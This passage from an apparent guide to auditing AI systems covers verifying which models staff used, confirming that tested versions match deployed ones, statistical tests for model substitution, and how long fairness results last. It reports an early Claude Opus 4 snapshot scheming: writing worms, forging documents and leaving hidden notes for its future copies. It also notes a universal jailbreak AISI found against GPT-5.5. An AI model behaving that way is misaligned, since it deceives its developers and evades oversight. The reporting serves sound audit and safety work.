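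It is more useful to ask staff "Which models did you use in March, and which was the best?" than "Is this list complete?", because the auditor can compare the answers with the logs, while the second question invites staff to agree with their employer. Staff are less reliable on matters of judgement. For example, in informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated the figure as very loose evidence.

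Staff also need to feel safe when they answer. Latham & Watkins notes that SB 53 requires whistleblower channels and policies against retaliation, and that New York's final law doesn't provide these protections. The auditor should interview staff without their managers present and ask the company to waive any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from naming a model.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems would try to escape human control. This objection is sound for a claim such as "our internal models are safe". It applies much less to "these are all the models our staff used between 1 March and 29 May", which an auditor can check with the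 records described here even while researchers disagree about how dangerous the models are.

Some of that claim still rests on the company's word. The company decides what counts as a separate model, and one training run can produce hundreds of checkpoints. The auditor can settle this by agreeing on a rule beforehand, such as counting any checkpoint once someone uses it for work other than testing it. Hidden hardware and altered logs will be harder to deal with until audits at the highest assurance level become feasible. Until then, the auditor should report the 5 million unexplained chip-hours, list any records the company refused to hand over, and name the manager who signed the statement that no other models were in use.

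## Checking that the system tested is the one in use

A developer may give the auditor one version of a model and release another. Developers normally know when the two versions differ, so the auditor can ask them. A provider may also release the version the auditor tested and later answer requests with a different model under the same name, and customers may see no sign of the switch.

### Auditing a version that never ships

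Developers often give outside testers an unfinished checkpoint, because waiting for them to test the final weights would delay the release. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, assessed an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people it is supposed to serve. The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

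Anthropic published these findings in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. It blamed them largely on the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, which it had not yet fixed. Anthropic had no results from the same tests for the final model but believed, based on similar scenarios of its own, that the final model behaved roughly like others in use. Readers could conclude that an early version of Opus 4 schemed readily under Apollo's prompts, but they had to rely on Anthropic's judgement about the version they could buy.

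Apollo Research later compared the snapshot with the released model on the same seven tasks. *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that the released model schemed about half as often when the prompt gave it no goal, or gave it one without stressing it. When the prompt said that nothing except the goal mattered, the overall rate did not change significantly. This fits poorly with Anthropic's explanation, because a fix for excessive obedience should have reduced scheming most under the strongest prompts. Even the halved rate was higher than that of any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. The snapshot was therefore a fair guide to the released model under strong prompts but a poor one under mild prompts, which nobody could have known without rerunning the tests.

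Apollo remains unsure whether its advice was too cautious. It now says it should have recommended investigating the scheming and doing more safety training before deployment. Such advice suits an unfinished model better, since the developer can act on it before release.

The ranking of Meta's Llama 4 misled readers in the opposite direction, because the tested version looked better than the one people could get. LMArena ranks models by the votes of website visitors, who compare anonymous answers from two models and choose the better one. In April 2025, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place, but the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta offered for download was a different version. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000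 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The original ranking showed that Meta could build a model that voters liked, but it was not evidence that the downloadable version was good.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. It also found that LMArena did not guarantee that a ranked version matched the model customers reached through the public API. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, has since supported part of their account. According to The Decoder, he told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used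 different models for different benchmarks. Each score could therefore be accurate even though no single model earned them all.

LMArena now lists only models that are available to the public. If it tested more than ten models in parallel before release, it marks the scores as provisional until each model has 2,000 votes cast after its release. Its policy requires companies that host other developers' models to keep the listed version unchanged, but has no explicit rule like this for developers that host their own models.

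System cards from 2026 state more carefully what outsiders tested, but that still isn't always the version in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. It got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final setup because of a "configuration issue" in the version it was given. OpenAI says the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its separate outside testing campaigns had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that readers have only OpenAI's word for this. The objection is fair, at least for the jailbreak AISI found, because blocking other jailbreaks is weak evidence that the launch version blocks that one.

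SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the API's biological filters switched off. It could measure the more recent checkpoint's knowledge of virology, but it drew no clear conclusion about how accurately the model would refuse dangerous requests in public use. Apollo likewise limited its conclusion on GPT-5.5 to "the evaluated checkpoint". This wording doesn't overstate what was tested, but a customer still needs to be told how the checkpoint differs from the product.

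Testing the final weights solves this problem only until the next update. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. Six weeks later OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT and left the old one in its coding product, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) calls the old one the July version and the new one the August version. A ChatGPT user who looked up METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in September would have found results for the July version, not the August version then in ChatGPT.

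An auditor who receives a pre-release checkpoint should ask the developer to state in writing whether the released model has the same weights. If it doesn't, the auditor should repeat a fixed part of the tests on the public product before applying any finding to it.

### When the name stays and the model changes

Facchini distinguishes two ways the system behind an identifier can change. In version drift, the provider changes how it serves the same model, for instance by altering a filter or a default setting. In product drift, the provider replaces the model, redirects requests to another or retires it. A provider may have innocent reasons for either, but it can also save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one.

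The simplest check is to log the version that many APIs return with each response. If the retail chain's provider returned a version, and it changed on 12 May while the chain was still requesting "Small 3", the chain would know that the provider was reporting a new model under that name. But the provider writes the version string, and can change a filter or redirect a request without updating it. The chain's provider doesn't return a version, so the chain's auditor has to examine the system's answers.

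### Comparing one rate

Suppose Small 3 refused to score 5% of test applications on the day of the audit, and the auditor wants to know later whether the rate has risen to 8%. The number of responses needed from each version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The value of z₁ depends on how often the auditor will accept a false alarm, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5% significance. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real change of this size, and is 0.84 for 80% power. The calculation is then

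n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² = 7.84 × 0.1211 / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

The auditor needs about 1,055 responses each from the audited version and the current one. On average, the audited version would refuse about 53 times and a version with the higher rate about 84 times.

If the test finds no significant difference, the auditor can't conclude the model is the same. With 80% power, the test misses a rise to 8% one time in five. It misses smaller changes far more often, and the sample needed to detect a change grows quickly as the change gets smaller.

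| Refusal rate now, if it was 5% at the audit | Responses needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 432 |
| 8% | 1,055 |
| 6% | 8,146 |
| 5.3% | about 85,100 |

The last row is the case where the provider sends one request in ten to a substitute that refuses 8% of the time, which gives an overall refusal rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 8% = 5.3%. Comparing refusal rates can't detect a different model that also refuses 5% of applications, however large the sample, and that model could still give women lower scores than Small 3 does.

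The auditor can report a confidence interval for the change between versions, which is more useful than "no difference found". If both versions refuse 5% of 1,055 applications, the 95% confidence interval for the change in refusal rate runs from about −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points. The chain can compare that range with the smallest change that would affect its decisions. It should do the same for women's and men's pass rates, because its fairness criterion concerns them.

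### Comparing whole answers

A refusal rate records only whether each answer was a refusal. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows how to use more of the text. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers from each. A formula then scores the similarity of any two answers to the same prompt by how many positions in the text match.

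If the same model wrote all the answers, two API answers should on average be about as similar as two reference answers, or as an API answer and a reference answer. Suppose the average similarity is 0.62 among the API answers, 0.60 among the reference answers and 0.55 between the groups. The test statistic is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12, and it would be near zero if the distributions were identical. To find out whether chance could produce 0.12, the auditor shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least that high, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the two sources are the same. Gao and colleagues ran this test on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

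A difference doesn't prove that the provider has switched models, because an honest provider may use another temperature (the setting that controls randomness), penalise repeated words or add its own system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to ignore such choices and detect only answers from another model. The auditor runs a local copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each returned answer is to it. Each answer gets a score

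z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word fragment, added up over the answer. The auditor then picks the temperature that brings the total of all the scores closest to zero, which removes shifts that affect the whole batch. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. The threshold comes from running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

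On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. They simulated dishonest providers by mixing in real answers from other models. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, 200 requests gave at least a 69% chance of detection in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and request settings. An audit of this size cost less than $0.16 in API charges. Because the method uses the whole text, it needs far fewer responses than the refusal test above, which would need tens of thousands to detect a comparable mixture.

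The researchers also adapted Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same legitimate configurations, and it then had no power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests. The comparison is a little unfair, because the test was designed to detect any difference at all, but it shows how much power an auditor can lose by tolerating legitimate variation.

Under ordinary user settings, the test in *API-TAIL* never detected an older Qwen model served from the developer's own platform when that model supplied 10% of the answers, even with 400 requests. When the older model supplied 25% of the answers, the test detected it 7% of the time with 200 requests. When another provider served the same model, the detection rates with 200 requests were 69% at 10% substitution and 98% at 25%. A provider's settings can therefore hide a substitute, as well as make a service that uses the stated model look suspicious.

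By design, *API-TAIL* ignores changes in temperature, penalties and default prompts, though these may be what makes a fairness result go out of date. A clean result is evidence that the provider hasn't substituted another model, but the auditor still has to check the configuration separately. The method also requires a copy of the claimed model's weights, so it suits models that anyone can download. The chain's auditor could use it on Small 3 only if the provider supplied the weights or ran the scoring itself.

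### Using token probabilities

Some APIs return the probability the model gave to each token, or word fragment, which is much more informative than the text alone. Suppose Small 3 gave a 73% probability to the word "yes" on audit day and gives 70% now. By the sample-size formula above, an auditor would need about 3,550 text answers from each version to detect that difference reliably. With the probabilities, the auditor can notice it from one response from each version, although the comparison must allow for small numerical differences between computers.

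In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared tests for model substitution based on text, benchmark scores and token probabilities. They tried the tests against providers that stored a model's weights less precisely, swapped models at random, or recognised benchmark questions and answered those with the genuine model. They found that text-based tests were weak against subtle or adaptive substitution. Token probabilities were more reliable, but APIs often don't provide them.

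A provider that recognises test questions is the hardest case for an outside tester, because asking more questions of the same kind won't help. The auditor should send the test prompts from the chain's own account, mixed in with its normal traffic, and write the test applications in the style of real ones. Even then, a provider that calculates the returned probabilities itself could in principle falsify them.

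### Hashes and hardware attestation

With the provider's cooperation, the auditor can check the weights directly using a cryptographic hash, the same kind of fingerprint that the configuration record uses for prompts. The auditor computes the hash of the tested weights, and later someone computes the hash of the file on the production servers. If the hashes match, the files are for all practical purposes identical. The provider can publish a hash without revealing the weights, so protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to refuse.

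A matching hash shows that the provider has the right file, but not that the servers used it to answer the chain's requests. The hash also doesn't cover the system prompt, filters or routing unless the auditor hashes those files too. A copy of the model stored at lower precision has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically, so a mismatch is a reason to test the new file before drawing conclusions about its behaviour.

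Hardware attestation can link the model's weights file to its answers. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs there. The processor computes a hash of the software and weights loaded into that area and signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature, then compares the hash with the one from the audit. If the software in the protected area also signs each answer, the auditor can tell which weights produced it.

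Cai and colleagues think this could prove a model's identity, but note trade-offs between security, performance and providers' willingness to adopt it. The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer and check that every server answering the chain's requests has the protection. A filter or router outside the protected area could still change an answer or send the request elsewhere.

If the provider of Small 3 offers neither hashes nor attestation, the chain's auditor has to save a set of test applications with the model's answers on audit day and resubmit them later. If the auditor tests once a month at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 46% even if the model hasn't changed. Dividing the 5% among the twelve tests keeps the yearly chance at or below 5%, but detecting a rise in refusals from 5% to 8% then takes about 1,850 responses instead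 of 1,055.

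## Estimating how long a result stays true

If the retail chain retests its screening system every month, an audit result could be false for up to a month before the chain finds out. To decide how far to rely on the result between tests, the chain needs a rough estimate of how long it will stay true. Researchers have measured changes in rented models since 2023, but few have retested the same model identifier after a long interval.

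### Early measurements of drift

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, they asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, which was correct for half the list. It had also stopped following the prompt's request to reason step by step. Without that request, the March version scored 59.6%, so much of the fall probably came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to instructions.

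OpenAI offered the two versions as separate dated snapshots, so this was product drift. A customer could have avoided it for a while by pinning the March snapshot. Pinning helps less against version drift, where only the serving changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares a pinned Claude model's answers to moral questions in June and August, and concludes that pinning a model's weights does not fix its behavior. One component of the measured bias halved and another didn't change, so an auditor who tracked only the second would have seen no drift. The model also began refusing two veterinary questions.

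*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a larger change. When testers ran long conversations with ChatGPT-5 through the API in August 2025, it showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By October the balance had roughly reversed, while ChatGPT-4o had barely changed. However, the August figures came from an earlier benchmark run, and OpenAI can change which model the name used in the tests points to, so this may have been product drift too.

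According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), none of these drift studies states the smallest change it could detect. Chen and colleagues came closest by reporting that the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when they asked again. If 5% of a model's answers change in a month, an auditor can't call that drift without knowing how many would have changed in an hour.

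### A fairness audit repeated over 13 months

Facchini's study is the most useful one for estimating how long a fairness result lasts. Each model played a venture capitalist who reads a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, decides whether to invest, and names an amount in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. The names signalled gender and one of six origins, such as French or Han Chinese. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

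With three names for each combination of gender and origin, this made 2 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 216 founder profiles. Facchini submitted each profile 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run. The runs took place on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18–19 October 2026. They covered models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, and the 2026 runs added Anthropic's. In October each of six models also judged five other pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 calls.

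Facchini reports each effect as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual amounts vary. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders, and the standard deviation was about €36,000, so d was 0.47. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen founder from an elite university would get more than one from the other group about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the averages were equal.

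Facchini doesn't claim the premium is unfair, since an investor may learn something from a degree. The premium suited the study because it was large enough to track over time.

### The same identifier a year later

Of the four models in the first run, only GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same identifier, which referred to a dated snapshot. Facchini sent it the same prompts and compared nine effects between the two runs: elite education, being female, five origins and two university countries.

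The pattern of nine effects had changed. If nothing had really changed, differences this large would appear in about one in 200 comparisons (joint test, p = 0.005). The elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37, a premium for French names fell from 0.30 to zero, and the penalties for Chinese and British universities shrank by 60% and 79%. When Facchini ran the model again five weeks later, the elite premium was 0.38, so the variation between those two runs was too small to explain most of the year's change.

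The study gives weaker evidence about which effects changed. Each run contained 150 answers about the founder Marie Martin, but they reveal little about how the model treats other French names. Facchini's stricter test therefore treats the 36 names, rather than the 5,400 calls, as the sample. It also corrects for the extra false alarms from testing nine effects at once. No single change was statistically significant under this test. The auditor can say that the overall pattern changed, but can't be confident that the French premium in particular disappeared.

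The 2025 records are also incomplete. Facchini's software didn't log which version answered, and no OpenAI billing record survives from that month, so only the saved code identifies the model as GPT-4.1. Even with better logs, no one could tell from the answers alone whether OpenAI had changed how it served the model or quietly substituted another. Facchini also wrote three of the study's four hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data, so the results, though consistent with those three, don't test them independently.

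Whether the 2025 result was out of date by September 2026 depends on how large a change matters to the reader. Facchini also tested whether each effect could have changed by as much as 0.20, a bound chosen after the fact. The data ruled out a change that large for five of the nine effects, including elite education and being female. A reader who cared only about changes of 0.20 or more could therefore still rely on the 2025 figure for elite education, but not on the one for French founders, because the data didn't rule out a change of that size there.

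### Five weeks can be enough

A year is a long time in this market, but the last two runs were only 34 days apart. Facchini could compare five models whose identifiers had not changed.

| Model | Elite premium (d), 14 September 2026 | Elite premium (d), 18 October 2026 | Did the change survive the stricter test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | No |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.51 | 0.57 | No |
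| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | Yes |

Claude's average gap between elite and other founders nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to about €71,000, but d changed less because the amounts also became more spread out. A fund that had capped the acceptable gap at €50,000 would have passed Claude in September and failed it in October, although the API reported the same model version throughout.

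This could still be noise, because Facchini repeated each model only once and can't estimate the normal variation between runs. Within GPT-5.6 Sol's September run, the premium rose from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second, so the later fall to 0.17 may reflect an unstable model rather than anything OpenAI did. An auditor who wants to measure drift should run the test several times on the first date to get a reliable baseline for the second.

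Models can also drift gradually. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked several chatbots the same questions on different days. Every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two sets from the same day. After 25 days, the average difference for four of the model settings was 0.46 to 0.62 points, compared with 0.67 to 0.88 points between those settings and other models on the same day. The study collected the scores in the weeks before the American midterm elections, when political answers may have been unusually changeable, so the chain's hiring scores might drift more slowly.

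### Why a bias can outlast the evidence for it

The size of the elite premium kept changing, but it was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers. When six models judged six pitches each, the premium was clearly present in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The premium persisted in new models, but its form sometimes changed. When DeepSeek's older model invested, it gave elite founders an average of €30,435 more than other founders. Its successor gave them only €9,403 more, but their advantage in funding rate grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have reported an improvement. For Mistral, d rose from 0.23 to 0.51 even though the gap in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691, because the newer model's amounts varied much less. These comparisons also span a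 year, so they can't separate the effect of a new model from the effect of time. Only OpenAI's old and new models ran on the same day.

Facchini explains the pattern with a theory of evidence anchoring, which has two dimensions. The first is whether the audited property, such as a fault, belongs to a single model or to a whole class of models that learned from similar data. The second is whether an outside provider or the organisation accountable for the system controls changes to the model.

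If the chain downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers, the chain would decide when the model changed. A result about that model would then last as long as the chain left the system alone, whether the property was specific to the model or common to its class. But the chain rents Small 3, so the provider decides. If a bias is specific to Small 3, an update may remove it and make the audit irrelevant. If the bias is common to the whole class, it will probably survive an update, but the number in the audit report will describe a model that nobody is using. Facchini studied only the case of a rented model with a bias common to its class, and the rest of the theory remains untested.

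On this theory, a bias persists because each new model learns from much the same record of human decisions, but the audit evidence goes out of date because the auditor measured one model on one date. The organisation relying on the audit then has to defend a model it doesn't control using a measurement of one it may no longer have. Facchini proposes two remedies. Auditors could test a property across a provider's successive models, so the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. Alternatively, providers could give the organisation some control back by keeping fixed versions stable, announcing changes in advance and naming the version in every response.

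Testing successive models is a good way to learn the direction of a bias, but the chain's 80% criterion concerns its size. Even if the chain knew that every model in a family scores women a little lower, it couldn't tell whether the next one would produce a ratio of 85% or 78%. The study also followed a bias that was present from the start, whereas most clients want an auditor to confirm that a bias is absent. Nothing in the data suggests that a clean result for one model will hold for its successor, and similar training data is a reason to expect an old bias to come back.

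### How much notice providers give

The chain could at least plan its audits around changes if the provider announced them early enough. Facchini reviewed the public documents of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosts the DeepSeek models, and found notice periods of zero to six months for generally available models.

| Company | Minimum notice for generally available models | What happened to a model in the study |
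|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2.1: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still active |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: only the removal date published |
| Google | None stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare the notice given with a stated minimum, each company gave three months instead of six. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason. OpenAI gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, so the shorter notice isn't its usual practice. Mistral announced the end of Mistral Large 2.1 on 27 February 2026 and retired it on 31 May, although its *Model lifecycle policy* sets a minimum of six months.

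Some changes come much faster. Mistral's *Changelog* for 29 September 2026 lists a document-reading model, OCR 4.0, as retiring the next day. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and from 8 October sent every request for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If an auditor had tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on its release day, the result would have described a model that customers could use for only eight weeks. Customers' software would have kept working after the switch while still requesting the model by its old name.

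Providers can also change the minimum notice period. Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, an older page with entries up to September 2024, promised at least six months' notice and guaranteed that each new model would be available for at least a year. The current version, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, promises at least 60 days' notice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was on sale under the older terms, but its users got 76 days' notice in August 2025. Anthropic still publishes earliest retirement dates, normally a year after release, but calls them tentative. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model or notice of changes.

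Facchini argues that neither the organisation nor a regulator can tell from the audit or the model's answers when the evidence expires. This is too strong in practice for retirements, because OpenAI emails affected customers and publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check. The chain could set up an automatic alert in an afternoon. The argument is much stronger for version drift. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that they change how they serve a model even when the model itself stays the same, but their documents rarely date these changes. One exception is the new safety filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 on 1 July. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* mentions updates to its serving infrastructure "a few times a year" and describes a fingerprint in the API's responses that changes with them. The fingerprint also changes when the customer alters its own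 request settings, and it can't show whether women's scores have changed.

### A hypothetical calculation

Providers don't publish the figures needed to estimate how long a result will stay true, so the chain has to assume them. Suppose its system changes at random times, once every 10 days on average, and one change in 20 is material. Both numbers are invented, though the first is close to the 40 changes a year that the chain and its provider make in the earlier example.

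Material changes then arrive once every 10 × 20 = 200 days on average. If they arrive independently and at a steady rate, the probability that none has happened after t days is

P(t) = e^(−t/200)

where e is about 2.718. After 90 days the probability is e^(−0.45), or 64%. After 365 days it is e^(−1.825), or 16%. (If the changes came exactly every 10 days, there would be nine in 90 days, and the result would be almost the same, at 0.95⁹ or 63%.) The chance falls to one half after 139 days. A reader who wanted to be 95% sure that the result still stood could rely on it for only 10 days.

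The answer depends heavily on the share of changes that are material.

| Share of changes that are material | Still stands after 90 days | Still stands after a year | Chance falls to one half after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 69% | 693 days |
| 1 in 20 | 64% | 16% | 139 days |
| 1 in 5 | 17% | Less than 0.1% | 35 days |

New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Based on the top row of the table, that rule would look reasonable, but based on the middle row, most employers would have an outdated result by the end of that year.

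### Which assumptions fail

Small changes can add up, so it is a mistake to treat each one as either material or harmless. Suppose women pass the chain's screening at 85% of men's rate and each change lowers that ratio by half a percentage point. No single change looks important, but after eleven the ratio is 79.5% and the chain fails its criterion. The day-to-day drift in chatbots' political judgements suggests that real systems may sometimes change this way.

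Changes also don't arrive at a steady rate. Fable 5 was suspended and given a new filter within about three weeks of its release, so a result from release week was more likely to go out of date than the average rate suggests. Retirements happen on fixed dates. If an audit of GPT-4.1 finished on 14 September 2026, the formula would give a 54% chance that the result still held on 14 January 2027, even though OpenAI is due to switch the model off that day.

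The changes are also not independent. A provider that replaces a model may rewrite its system prompt and filters in the same week, and the chain may then adjust its own prompt in response. Changes that arrive together leave longer quiet periods than the same number spread evenly, but they can do more damage at once. Bunching can therefore make the formula underestimate both how long a result stays true and how much damage occurs when it stops being true.

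The share of changes that are material also varies from one finding to another. If women passed at 99% of men's rate, it would take a much larger change to bring them below 80% of men's rate than if they started at 81%. Two findings from the same audit can therefore stay true for very different periods, and the auditor should estimate each period separately.

A result that becomes false can become true again. Grok's faulty instructions of July 2025, for example, were active for only 16 hours. The formula gives the chance that no material change has happened since the audit, which may be lower than the chance that the finding is true on a particular day. For the chain, the chance of no change is the better measure, because a later repair doesn't help applicants who were rejected during a bad fortnight.

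Better data could replace some of these assumptions, but little exists yet. In Facchini's five-week comparison, one of the five models changed under the stricter test. If that change was material and the same rate continued, about 9% of results would still hold after a year. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the five-week rate runs from 0.5% to 72%, which means the share still holding after a year could be anywhere from about 95% to almost zero.

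The chain could collect its own data by rerunning its fairness test before and after every change it knows about. If 2 of 40 changes in a year were material, its best estimate would be 1 in 20, as in the calculation. But the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.6% to 17%, so the chance that a result lasts 90 days could range from 22% to 95%. The auditor can use such a calculation to show the chain that a result is more likely to last for months than for years, but shouldn't report 64% as a measured figure.

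## Choosing a date or a period, and testing the change process

Nobody can predict how long an AI audit result will stay true, so the auditor has to tie it to a definite time. The conclusion can describe one date or a past period, or the auditor can keep checking and update the conclusion as the system changes. Auditors of ordinary software also audit the process a company uses to change its products, which is a well-tested way to handle products that change constantly.

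### One date, a past period or continuous monitoring

Companies that handle other firms' data often commission a SOC 2 report. An outside accountant examines the company's controls (its procedures and technical safeguards for security and related matters) against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the controls on one date. In a Type II report, the accountant also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period, usually three to twelve months.

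Suppose the retail chain's provider has a rule that two engineers must approve every change to Small 3's filters. For a Type I report dated 30 June, the auditor reads the rule and checks that the provider has put it into practice. For a Type II report on January to June, the auditor samples changes from those months and checks that each one has both approvals. A provider that introduced the rule on 29 June could therefore get a clean Type I report but not a clean Type II report.

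The chain wants a conclusion about pass rates, which needs a period for a different reason. It receives about 27 applications a day, far too few to measure a pass rate on one date, so an auditor who wanted a one-day result would have to send invented applications. In three months the chain receives about 2,500. If half come from women, and 34% of women and 40% of men pass, the ratio is 85%. That figure is exact for those three months, but as an estimate of how the system treats applicants in general it has a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 94%, so the true ratio could be below the chain's 80% criterion. A full year of applications narrows the interval to between 81% and 89%, but by then the chain has run 41 versions of the system, so the auditor has to weigh a more precise estimate against covering more versions.

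With continuous monitoring, software recalculates the pass rates, resubmits fixed test applications and alerts someone when a result moves too far.

| Time frame | Possible conclusion for the chain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One date | On 30 June, this version scored matched applications from women and men alike | The next change may undo it |
| Past period | From January to June, women passed at 85% of men's rate | It averages over every version in use |
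| Continuous | The ratio has stayed above 80% so far, as of this morning | It covers only what somebody chose to measure |

A company's monitoring of its own system is a useful control, but it is not an audit. The auditor has to run the checks or test the company's monitoring to reach an independent conclusion.

### Events after the closing date

Auditors sign their reports some time after the period ends, and accountants handle what happens in between by asking when the underlying condition arose. Suppose the provider's audit period runs from January to the end of June and the auditor signs on 15 August. On 20 July the provider discovers that one engineer has been able to release changes without approval since March. The fault existed during the period, so the auditor has to reconsider the conclusion. On 1 August the provider abolishes its release committee. That is a new condition, so it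 doesn't affect the conclusion about the period, but the report should mention the change if readers would otherwise be misled.

After signing the report, the auditor has no duty to keep investigating, but must act if they learn of a fact that existed by 15 August and would have changed the report. Customers who want reassurance about September usually get a "bridge letter", in which the provider's managers state that the controls haven't materially changed since June. The auditor doesn't sign this letter, so customers are relying on the provider alone.

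The accountants' rule is harder to apply to a model's behaviour. Suppose on 20 July a researcher publishes a phrase that makes Small 3 give any application a score of 100. The weakness existed during the audit period if the provider has served the same version since June, but if the provider updated the model on 10 July, the update may have caused it. The auditor can then find out only by trying the phrase on the June version. The contract should therefore require the provider to keep that version in working order at least until the auditor signs.

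### Auditing the process instead of the product

Some software companies release changes many times a day. Their auditors test the controls over changes instead of testing every release, because the procedure for changing a product may stay the same for years.

Suppose a company makes 20 releases on each of 125 working days, or 2,500 in half a year. The auditor takes the full list from the release software and draws 59 at random. For each one, the auditor checks that somebody authorised the change, that a second engineer reviewed it, that it passed its tests before release, and that the company could have restored the previous version. If all 59 pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the releases skipped a step. (If 5% had, a clean sample would occur only 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, of the time.) A sample of 59 would also be enough for 25,000 releases, so the audit takes little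 more work when the company releases more often.

The auditor can sample even less where software enforces a step. If the release program rejects any change without a second approval, the auditor can submit an unapproved change and confirm that the program blocks it. After that, the auditor only needs to check who could have altered or bypassed the program during the period.

This is the best argument that ordinary scoping already works for AI, and auditors have begun to apply it. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, wants them to examine changes to AI models at least as rigorously as changes to other software. It warns of "silent logic shifts", in which a model behaves differently after retraining and nobody has clearly documented the change.

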